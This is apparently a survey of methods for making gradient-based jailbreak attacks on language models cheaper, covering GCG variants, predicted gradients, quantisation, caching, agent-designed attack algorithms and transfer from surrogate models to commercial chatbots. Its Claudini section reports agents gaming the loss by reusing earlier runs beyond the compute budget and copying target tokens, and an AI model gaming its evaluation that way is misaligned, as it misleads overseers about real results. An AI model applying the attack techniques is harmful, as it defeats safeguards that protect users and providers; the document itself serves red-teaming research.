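*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, by a team at Spotify, removes the backward pass from the attack. The team first runs forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. For each token, they record the input gradient, scaled to length 1, and the model's hidden state at an intermediate layer (the list of numbers that represents the token there). They then fit a table of weights that predicts the gradient from the hidden state. During the attack, they run the model only up to that layer and multiply the hidden state by the table to estimate the gradient.

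In idealised, infinitely wide networks, hidden states and gradients follow a joint normal distribution, so the best guess of the gradient is a linear function of the hidden state. This is the theoretical argument for using a linear predictor, but the result is not guaranteed to hold in real networks.

In most of the experiments, the attacks altered the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, which an attacker can do only when running the model directly. Against Qwen3-4B, the one-step attack processed 5.1 prompts per second with exact gradients and 60.5 with predicted ones. Predicted gradients lowered its success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the higher speed raised the number of successes per second from 0.65 to 4.11.

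Taking more steps helped much less than it does with exact gradients:

| Model | Exact, 1 step | Exact, 10 steps | Predicted, 1 step | Predicted, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 72.1% | 11.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 49.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The paper suggests that errors compound from step to step. Bias would explain this, because the predictor always makes the same error for the same hidden state, and hidden states change little between small steps.

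In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the exact ones and agreed on about 60% of the signs. That is close to the share of correct signs in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but getting a chatbot to comply with a harmful request is harder than getting a classifier to mislabel an image. Cosine similarity also predicted success poorly. A predictor trained on prompts from another benchmark had a lower cosine similarity on HarmBench (0.33 compared with 0.39) but a higher success rate (20.7% compared with 12.6%). Attacks with the exact gradient succeeded only 6.1% of the time in this test, so the underlying one-step attack was weak.

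The method suits GCG better, because GCG still tests candidates exactly. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 50.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact gradients. For Llama 2, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. These differences are within the margin of error. The attack ran 1.5 to 3 times faster with predicted gradients. This speedup is surprisingly large, because the gradient took so little of the time in the GCG timings for Llama 3 described earlier. It may depend on the implementation or the number of candidates.

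These results don't show how good the predictions are. The team's random baseline used one random sequence of tokens per request, with no search. A more informative baseline would have proposed random swaps and tested them with forward passes, the way GCG tests its candidates. If that worked equally well, it would support Rando and colleagues' view that such attacks are close to random search.

Fitting the predictor also requires exact gradients from the same model. An attacker without the memory for a backward pass would have to rent larger hardware to fit it. In the team's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the predictor saved that much time after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts. A new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new predictor.

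### Reusing layers between steps

In a PGD attack, the input changes only slightly at each step, so much of each forward pass repeats the one before. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) measured this for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. After ten steps, the input to each layer changed by 0.7% to 10% per step, and by less than 1% in a version trained to resist attacks.

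Spiking-PGD compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold, it reuses the layer's old output. A higher threshold skips more layers, which lets the attacker take more steps with the same computation.

Reusing a layer's old output breaks the chain rule, because that output doesn't depend on the current input and the software returns a gradient of zero. Hou and colleagues therefore pass the gradient back through the layer's weights as if the layer had just run. This made the attack much stronger at low budgets.

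Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD and two similar attacks did with the same amount of compute, measured relative to 20 ordinary PGD steps. The advantage was largest when little compute was allowed. Spiking-PGD weakens as the threshold rises, and weakens faster when the attacker may change each pixel by more, because the activations then change more between steps.

Hou and colleagues say that gradients also become highly similar from step to step, but their measurements are less clear. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients were still changing by 1% to 74% per step, depending on the layer. Gradients that change this much can still point in roughly the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients, which corresponds to a relative change of 45% if the gradients have equal length.

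Hou and colleagues also used the method for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. They say it nearly matched ordinary adversarial training with under 30% of the computation, but their results table gives 44% for the setting that came that close. At 28% of the computation, accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 43.7%.

Even the 44% figure may overstate the savings, because a skipped layer still has to pass a gradient back, which takes about as much computation as running the layer forward. If the figure counts only forward computation, an attack that runs 44% of its layers forward uses about 72% of the original total. The method also needs more memory than PGD, since it keeps every layer's input and output from one step to the next. The experiments cover only small image classifiers and graph networks, so the method's value for large language models is unknown.

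### Low-precision weights

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually by rounding each to the nearest of a small set of values. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 should shrink a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. The actual figure is somewhat higher because the software also stores scaling factors and usually keeps some parts at higher precision. *QLoRA* (2023), a method for fine-tuning quantised models, reports about 5 GB for a model of this size. It passes gradients through frozen 4-bit weights to a small set of trainable ones, and an attacker can pass gradients through to the input in the same way.

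Quantising the weights does not shrink the activations. For a 100-token prompt, the total memory for the 7-billion-parameter model falls from about 14 GB to 5 GB. For the 32,768-token text, it falls only from 100 GB to 91 GB, or from 25 GB to 16 GB with checkpointing. The savings are most useful for large models and short prompts. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 50 GB at the ratio reported for QLoRA, so it fits on one 80 GB card.

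If the target uses 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy gives the gradient of a slightly different model. The rounding errors in the weights are the same at every step, so they bias the gradient, and more steps don't average them out. Losses measured on the copy have a similar error. It is therefore safer to compute gradients on the copy but test at least the final text on the original. This test needs no backward pass.

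Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) showed in *Jagged Robustness* that the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model can react differently to the same text. They optimised 20 tokens to make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit version refused. On new requests, a judge model found that the 4-bit version complied more often than the 16-bit version, by 8.2 percentage points without the added text and 13.6 with it. Most of the increase in this gap came from the 16-bit version refusing more. The effect is modest, and it was measured on one model and reported without confidence intervals. Because the tokens were optimised to produce a difference, text from an ordinary attack would probably carry over better between versions.

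If only the target's weights are quantised, its output still varies smoothly with the input, but fast 4-bit kernels often don't support the backward pass needed to compute gradients. Agnihotri and colleagues converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit numbers with the same values and used ordinary backpropagation. This gives the right gradient but loses the memory savings, since 4 billion weights take 8 GB again instead of about 2 GB.

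Rounding the activations makes the gradient vanish. A function that rounds to whole numbers, for example, turns both 2.30 and 2.31 into 2, so its slope is zero there, as it is almost everywhere. A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 in the backward pass, much as BPDA does with a purifier. This gives a usable but biased gradient.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that quantising only the weights of image classifiers gave no apparent robustness. When the activations were quantised too, some gradient attacks did worse than attacks that use no gradient, a sign that the gradients had become misleading. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found the same sign in 2-bit classifiers that used tanh, but not in ones that used ReLU6, a capped version of ReLU. It therefore attributes the problem mainly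 to tanh, which flattens out for large inputs.

Rounding can distort gradients even at normal precision. When a classifier's score for the right label is 20 higher than for any other, it gives each wrong label a probability of at most about two in a billion. With only a few labels, the right label's probability then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so part of the loss gradient becomes zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses such errors and scales the loss to keep them small. On three sets of small images, this produced stronger attacks than standard losses did.

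### Detecting false robustness

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness even if the gradient was poor, but an attack may fail only because the gradient was poor. Researchers call this problem gradient masking when the model's own gradients are uninformative. An evaluator's approximation can cause the same problem even when the model's gradients are informative.

One check is to run an attack that needs no gradient from the target, or to transfer adversarial examples from another model. An attacker with good gradients should do better than one without them. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) applied this check to classifiers with 1-bit weights or activations. Black-box attacks beat white-box PGD, which showed that much of the apparent robustness was false. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey, describes the same risk of false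 robustness in heavily quantised language models, and says attackers can get around it by making examples on a full-precision copy.

An attack's success rate should rise with more steps until it levels off. The attack with predicted gradients failed this check on Qwen3-4B, where it succeeded less often after ten steps than after one. The success rate should also rise when the attacker may make larger changes, and reach nearly 100% if those changes can be large enough. The 1-bit classifiers passed this second check even though other checks revealed masking, so passing it does not rule out masking.

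Software errors can also make a model look robust. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last image it reached, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. The remedy is to keep the best image found and, if the defence behaves randomly, to retest it.

The most direct check is to repeat the attack on a small sample with exact gradients, computed using checkpointing or rented hardware. The Spotify team did this on 50 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. None of their attacks on Llama 2 succeeded with predicted gradients, in either one step or ten, but the ten-step attack succeeded on 26% of the same requests with exact gradients.

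## Cheaper search over tokens

In a GCG iteration with 512 candidates, computing the gradient with frozen weights takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Testing the candidates takes 512 forward passes, about 250 times as much. Over 500 iterations, the attacker runs 256,000 forward passes to test candidates and only 500 backward passes. A faster attack therefore has to test fewer candidates or use less compute on each test.

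This does little to help an attacker who is short of memory. In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama 3 8B with 16, 32 and 64 candidates per iteration. Going from 16 to 64 raised the running time from 40 to 141 minutes and the success rate from 50% to 62%, but peak memory stayed at 40.8 GB. Their software tests candidates in small groups, and they attribute the peak mainly to computing the gradient and the loss.

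Computing the gradient takes a larger share of the attack's time when there are fewer candidates to test. At the speeds reported earlier for Llama 3, testing 64 candidates would take about 0.15 seconds and computing the gradient 0.1 seconds, so removing the gradient would make the attack up to 1.7 times faster. A small number of candidates could therefore explain much of the surprisingly large speedup in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*.

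### Filtering candidates with a small model

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced probe sampling, an early way to save forward passes by filtering the candidates with a small "draft" model. The draft model was mostly GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the target models had 7 billion. A pass through the draft takes about a fiftieth of the computation of a pass through the target.

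The draft model computes the loss of all 512 candidates, while the target model computes the loss of a random sample of 32. The attacker then checks how similarly the two models rank the sample. The more similar the rankings, the fewer of the draft model's lowest-loss candidates the attacker keeps. The target model computes the loss of the candidates kept, and the attacker picks the one with the lowest target loss from these and the sample.

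The agreement score is

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1)),

where k is the size of the sample and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. If the target ranks three candidates 1, 2, 3 and the draft ranks them 1, 3, 2, the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 0.75. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score 0. The number of candidates kept is proportional to 1 − α. GPT-2's average score was 0.45, so the target tested about 67 candidates per iteration: 32 in the sample and about 35 that the draft had chosen.

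The reported speedup of up to 5.6 times on harmful requests to Llama 2 7B also depends on simulated annealing. This older search method sometimes accepts a change that worsens the loss, but less often as the search goes on. Annealing alone cut the computation to a quarter, presumably because the search can accept a candidate without testing all the others.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Time per iteration | Trillion FLOPs per iteration | Success rate |
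|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.2 s | 202 | 69% |
| GCG with annealing | 2.7 s | 51 | 68% |
| GCG with a draft model | 2.6 s | 41 | 81% |
| GCG with both | 1.6 s | 32 | 74% |

The draft model made plain GCG 3.5 times faster but GCG with annealing only 1.7 times faster. On Vicuna, the draft model and annealing together gave a 3.2-fold speedup.

It is unclear how much the draft model's ranking helps. With the formula above, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.45 would mean GPT-2's ranking was useless. The standard version of this coefficient has a 6 in place of the 3 and gives 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If the team's software used that version, 0.45 is moderate agreement.

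A later comparison suggests that the draft model added little. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that probe sampling with 512 candidates had a 56.8% success rate on Llama 2 and took 12 minutes. Plain GCG with only 64 candidates reached 58.2% in 7 minutes, with a lower loss. Both attacks probably tested a similar number of candidates on the target model, so the candidates selected with the draft model seem to have been no better than random ones.

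### Computing the unchanged text once

When the altered tokens come after the request, every candidate begins with the same text. In most language models a token attends only to earlier tokens, so the keys and values for this shared text are the same for all candidates. The attacker can compute them once and reuse them without changing the losses.

Reusing the request's keys and values saves more when the request makes up a larger share of the tokens. In HarmBench, requests average 78 tokens and target replies 93, and the altered text is usually 20 tokens long, so reuse avoids recomputing about 41% of the tokens in each test. Wang and colleagues measured a reduction of about 40% in running time across six attacks and five models.

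Ordinary caching saves time but can use a lot of memory, because the software makes a copy of the cache for every candidate it tests at once. In Llama 2 7B, the keys and values take about 0.5 MB per token, or 41 MB for a 78-token request, so 512 copies take 21 GB. Wang and colleagues keep a single copy and expand it for one layer at a time, discarding the expanded version before the next layer. For GCG on Llama 2, they measured:

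| Caching | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 min | 35 GB |
| One copy per candidate | 142 min | 100 GB |
| One shared copy | 142 min | 30 GB |

Success rates with the shared copy and without a cache differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. The team summarises the benefit as 40% less time and 50% less memory, but the time saving is relative to no caching and the memory saving is relative to ordinary caching. Compared with no caching, the shared copy saves only about 14% of memory for GCG on Llama 2. The advantage over ordinary caching is also smaller for newer models such as Llama 3, whose caches are already smaller because several attention heads share the same keys and values.

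### Changing several tokens at once

GCG changes one token per iteration, so replacing all 20 tokens takes at least 20 iterations. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces I-GCG, which can combine several swaps in one iteration. After testing the usual candidates, the attacker takes the few with the lowest losses and builds a series of merged texts from them. The first contains the best swap, the second contains the best two, and so on.

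Two token swaps that each lower the loss may raise it when combined, so the attacker also has to test the merged texts. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes this step for taking extra time, and instead replaces several tokens in each candidate from the start. But the extra time is small for a search with 512 candidates, because I-GCG adds fewer than ten passes per iteration.

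I-GCG makes two other changes. It starts from text that has already worked on an easier request, and it uses a longer target reply that makes the model more likely to continue with harmful content. The team tested each change separately on 50 requests to Llama 2:

| Version | Average iterations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 510 | 54% |
| Several tokens at once | 418 | 72% |
| Start from earlier text | 64 | 68% |
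| Longer target reply | 955 | 82% |
| All three changes | 55 | 100% |

Nearly all of the ninefold reduction in iterations comes from the starting text. Changing several tokens at once reduced iterations by only 18%. Finding the starting text also takes computation, although an attacker with many requests can spread that computation across them.

These gains may be specific to Llama 2. Li and colleagues tested I-GCG and GCG on five models. I-GCG did better on Llama 2, with a success rate of 90% compared with 58%, but worse on the other four. On Qwen3.5-4B, for example, I-GCG succeeded 58% of the time and GCG 78%. Averaged over all five models, I-GCG's success rate was one percentage point lower than GCG's.

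### Choosing better candidates

Faster-GCG tries to find good swaps with fewer tests. It lowers the ranking of tokens far from the current one, where GCG's gradient estimate is least reliable. It also draws the higher-ranked swaps more often, whereas GCG draws at random from its shortlists.

The third change is a record of every text already tested. GCG can swap a token and later swap it back, returning to a text it has already rejected. This happens more when the search favors the highest-ranked swaps, because it keeps proposing the same ones. On Llama 2, Faster-GCG succeeded 66% of the time with the record and 42% without it.

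In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 with different numbers of candidates:

| Attack | Candidates per iteration | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64 | 7 min | 58.2% |
| GCG | 512 | 49 min | 65.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 7 min | 66.0% |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 49 min | 67.2% |

The Faster-GCG paper concludes that its method is about seven times faster than GCG, because it matches GCG's success rate with 64 candidates instead of 512. With the same number of candidates, the two methods take equally long. GCG's success rate falls by about 7 percentage points when it uses only 64, but an attacker who only needs some successful texts might accept that. Across all five models with 64 candidates, the average success rate was 69.5% for Faster-GCG and 65.8% for GCG.

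### Running PGD on mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxation avoids testing hundreds of candidates by allowing inputs that lie between tokens. At each position, the attacker replaces the token with nonnegative weights, summing to 1, over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens, so the attacker can take small gradient steps, as in an attack on an image.

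Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a gradient step changes these to (0.8, 0.4, 0), which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Geisler and colleagues use a projection that subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. Here it subtracts 0.1 and returns (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third token's weight is now zero, and over many steps this can leave only a few tokens with nonzero weight at each position. In an example attack on a Falcon model, the number of possible tokens per position fell from about 65,000 to about 10.

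The attacker must still convert the mixture to real text. Choosing the token with the largest weight turns (0.7, 0.3, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which may undo the attack's progress. Earlier relaxation methods mostly failed against chatbots, partly for this reason. Geisler and colleagues add a second projection that pushes the weights towards fewer tokens. They also convert the mixture to text at every step, measure the loss of that text and keep the best text found. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds terms to the loss that penalise mixtures far from a single token.

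A step of PGD takes about as much computation as three forward passes, including the one that tests the text. Geisler and colleagues compared it with GCG on Vicuna, where GCG used 256 candidates and needed about 86 times as much computation per iteration. PGD ran 28.2 iterations per second and GCG ran 0.3, which is a similar gap. But PGD makes less progress per iteration, so they estimate that it is up to ten times more efficient overall. After 60 seconds per prompt, the success rates were 87% for PGD and 83% for GCG.

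The 60 seconds for PGD is the time for a batch of 25 prompts divided by 25, so someone attacking a single prompt would gain less. The method also doesn't reduce gradient memory, because every step needs a backward pass.

### Comparing the speedups

The reported savings measure different things:

| Method | Reported saving over GCG | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe sampling with annealing | 5.6 times | Time per iteration |
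| Shared prefix cache | 1.6 times on Llama 2 | Total time for the same search |
| I-GCG | 9 times | Iterations, with a different starting text and target reply |
| Faster-GCG | 7 times | Total time at similar success, with 64 candidates instead of 512 |
| PGD on mixtures | Up to 10 times | Time to a similar result, shared among 25 prompts |

The baseline success rate of GCG on Llama 2 ranges from 17% in the Spotify team's tests to 69% in those by Zhao and colleagues, because the tests used different requests, search budgets and ways of judging success. An attacker also cannot multiply the savings from different methods. Caching leaves the search unchanged and would speed up most of the other methods, but probe sampling and Faster-GCG both save time by testing fewer candidates on the target model, so much of their benefit overlaps.

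*Claudini* compared 33 existing methods more fairly. Each method had 10¹⁷ FLOPs to optimise 15 input tokens so that a model would produce ten random tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this is enough for about 286,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses. Random targets remove the advantage of a well-chosen reply or starting text, so the comparison measures only the quality of the search.

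The final loss, averaged over five models, was 4.43 for GCG and 4.44 for PGD on mixtures. Probe sampling reached 4.10 and the multi-token update from I-GCG reached 3.88. These gains are modest given how much results varied between targets. Faster-GCG did far worse than GCG, at about 10.8, although its paper reports that it beat GCG on harmful requests. *Claudini* may have used the 2024 version, which always takes the highest-ranked swaps.

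*Claudini*'s compute accounting puts PGD at a disadvantage. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, but with frozen weights a backward pass takes only about as much compute as one forward pass. Correcting this would give PGD about a third more steps and barely change the result for GCG.

Tuning made more difference than most of the new methods. An automatic search over GCG's settings lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, while the best of the 33 untuned methods reached 3.23. If a new attack beats GCG's default settings, better tuning may explain why.

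### Algorithms designed by AI agents

The main purpose of *Claudini*, published in March 2026 and later revised, was to have AI agents improve attack algorithms. An agent starts with the code and results of existing methods. It writes a new algorithm, runs it on a GPU under a fixed FLOP budget, examines the loss and tries again, usually about 100 times. The algorithm, not the agent, generates the adversarial text. The researchers then test the algorithms on targets the agent has not seen.

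In one experiment, agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They developed their algorithms on a single harmful query. On 40 new queries, the best algorithm made the model misclassify 80%, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. The team picked the best algorithm from each run by its success on the same 40 queries, so the 80% and 75% figures are probably somewhat too high.

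In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms on the random-token task, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. The team then tested these algorithms on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist such attacks. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so their algorithms carried over to a new model and a new task.

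The improvement was uneven, however. On the random-token task, the best agent-designed algorithms averaged a loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method, but they did slightly worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, even though Llama 2 was one of the three models used to develop them.

Most of the progress came from combining existing methods and tuning the result. Claude Opus 4.6's best algorithm on random tokens merges two variants of a continuous relaxation with another attack's method for rescaling gradients. Claude's most successful line of algorithms included 46 versions that changed only the settings. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as changing a few tokens at random.

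The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier work. With all 33 methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the random targets it was developing against. When it started with only GCG and internet access, it reached 2.12. In that run it found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use as the draft model. GPT-5.5 reached a loss of 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it, mostly because it kept adjusting GCG's settings.

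Some agents found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. One started each run from the best text of the previous run, which let it use more computation than the budget allowed. The researchers considered this cheating, although I-GCG also got most of its speedup by starting from earlier text. The difference is whether the comparison counts the computation that produced the text. GPT-5.5 copied the target tokens into the starting input, which was possible because the input was longer than the target. This gave a very low loss on random tokens, but the algorithm did worse than the tuned existing methods at prompt injection.

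Designing an algorithm this way takes much more computation than using it. If all 100 experiments on random tokens used their full budget on each of five targets, they took 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 500 times as much as one attack. But the design work is done only once, and the team has released the algorithms. An attacker short of GPU memory would benefit less, because a FLOP budget doesn't limit memory and the best algorithms still need the target's gradient.

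## Attacking a small model to reach a large one

An attacker who lacks the memory or the weights needed to compute the target's gradient can optimise the input on another model, called a surrogate, and submit the result to the target. The attack transfers if that input also works on the target.

### What a small surrogate saves

With 512 candidates, 500 iterations and a text of 100 tokens, GCG takes about as much computation as 257,000 forward passes. That comes to 26 quadrillion FLOPs on a surrogate with 0.5 billion parameters, and 411 quadrillion on a target with 8 billion. The surrogate's weights take 1 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for the target's.

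Testing the finished text on the target requires generating only one reply. For a 100-token prompt and a 250-token reply, this takes about 5.6 trillion FLOPs, or 0.02% of the compute used on the surrogate. If the target runs on someone else's server, the attacker pays for one query instead.

These savings in computation have to make up for a lower success rate. The attacker can run 16 surrogate attacks with the computation of one direct attack, so surrogate attacks give more successes per FLOP if their success rate on the target is more than a sixteenth of the direct rate. If direct attacks succeed 80% of the time, the threshold is 5%. But this comparison counts success on any request, and an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request gains nothing from a surrogate attack that fails on it.

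### Transfer between image classifiers

Researchers noticed transfer as soon as they began attacking neural networks with gradients. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes altering images of handwritten digits until a small network got them all wrong, then giving the images to other networks. Images made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate images.

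Goodfellow and colleagues observed that models fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong label. They suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data, and that this classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of that data. In their view, adversarial examples fill broad regions that overlap between models, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had pictured them as occupying small, isolated pockets.

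In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack models they could only query. They generated inputs, used the target model to label them, and trained a substitute model on the labelled data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that attacks optimised on the substitute worked against machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

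Liu and colleagues tested transfer on larger networks, using 100 photographs and five ImageNet classifiers. Between 61% and 95% of the images optimised on one classifier fooled another, depending on the pair. These images had fairly large changes, averaging about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the classifier they were optimised on, but they transferred poorly. Using classifiers with similar designs didn't reliably improve transfer. Images made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than images made for two larger ResNets did.

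Making the target give a specific wrong label was much harder. Images optimised on a single classifier almost never did so on another.

### Shared gradients and shared features

A surrogate's gradient serves as an estimate of the target's, so progress again depends on the angle between the two. A small step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by approximately

ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ,

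where ∇L is the target's input gradient, ‖∇L‖ is its length and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, found that both factors in this formula affect transfer. Targets with large input gradients are easier to attack, and surrogates work better when their gradients align with the target's. The study also found that simpler models, which suit an attacker with little memory, usually make better surrogates because their loss is more stable and gradient steps reach better solutions.

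Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet classifiers were nearly perpendicular, but even slight alignment can help an attack transfer. For a 224-by-224 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.003 with the target model's gradient, so a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would be almost 20 times better aligned. Liu and colleagues also found that the boundaries between labels lie in similar places in different models, so a large enough change can cross the boundary in both.

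Models trained on similar data may align because they learn the same features. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies that support this. In 2017 Florian Tramèr and colleagues identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple models. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that different models learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can alter. An attack that alters such a pattern should affect every model that relies on it.

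### Why several surrogates help

Optimising against several surrogates at once favours changes that work on all of them. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the target, have a cosine of c. The average gradient of k surrogates, each scaled to the same length, then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

With c = 0.05, four surrogates raise the cosine from 0.05 to 0.09, and eight raise it to 0.12. If c is zero, adding surrogates doesn't help. If c is 0.9, one surrogate is already nearly as good as many.

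Liu and colleagues used ensembles to solve the problem of specific wrong labels. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their loss as

−log(Σ αᵢJᵢ(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖,

where Jᵢ is the probability that model i gives the chosen label, αᵢ is the model's weight in the ensemble, and the last term limits the change to the image. For the first time, a large share of images received the chosen label from a model outside the ensemble. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels were unknown to the team.

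With this loss, if one surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, most of the gradient usually comes from the first, which the attack has already fooled. Adding up the models' separate losses instead puts more weight on the second.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) found that ensembles also help when the target does a different task. Attacks trained on four ImageNet classifiers transferred better than attacks trained on one when the targets were classifiers for other image datasets. But the gain depends on how the surrogates differ. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten copies of a small classifier from different random starting points. Attacks optimised on one, three, five or seven copies transferred about equally well to the others.

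An ensemble of small surrogates can take as much computation to attack as one large model. The largest ensemble that Zou and colleagues used for GCG had two models with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. Together their weights take 80 GB, although an attacker who loads them one at a time needs room for only 26 GB. Either way, every candidate needs a pass through all four models, which takes as much computation as a pass through a single 40-billion-parameter model. An ensemble therefore saves computation only if its models have fewer parameters in total than the target.

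### GCG's transfer to commercial chatbots

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised three texts on open models and tested them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. They optimised two of the texts on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and the third on both Vicuna models and two Guanaco models. They also joined the three into one longer text.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
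|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna texts | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco text | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude. The closest figures in the table are in the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of the four texts worked. With every chatbot, a single short text succeeded on less than half of the requests. Adding the Guanaco models seems to have helped greatly on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4, though this comparison uses only three texts.

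Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, might explain the high rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had partly learned to imitate the target. The low rate on Claude 2 may be partly due to a filter that seemed to block some prompts before they reached the model.

They also found that running GCG for fewer iterations sometimes improved transfer. After many iterations, the text can become too specialised to the surrogate, so more computation can strengthen the attack on the surrogate while weakening it on the target.

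### Replications with more models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three texts on each of the same groups of surrogates and measured how much the texts increased the share of harmful replies. Some texts transferred to MPT-7B-Chat or Guanaco 7B. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all three of which were trained on preferences between replies. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

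Using a smaller model from the same family didn't reliably help. Zou and colleagues found that texts optimised on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

These failures don't show that transferable texts are rare. Direct attacks on Llama 2 13B increased harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, so the search often failed even on the model it was optimising against. Meade and colleagues also used a stricter test of harmfulness than Zou and colleagues, who had partly relied on matching phrases. In 2025, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* used continuous relaxation instead of GCG and again reported transfer from Llama 2 and Vicuna to other open models and GPT-3.5.

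### Images that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial images transfer between more than 40 vision-language models, which take both images and text. They optimised each image to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on but had almost no effect on others, even when two models shared the same language model or image encoder. By contrast, adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and adversarial text can transfer between chatbots.

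An image optimised on an ensemble of eight models worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the ensemble. It needed about as many gradient steps as an image optimised on one model, though each step took eight times the computation.

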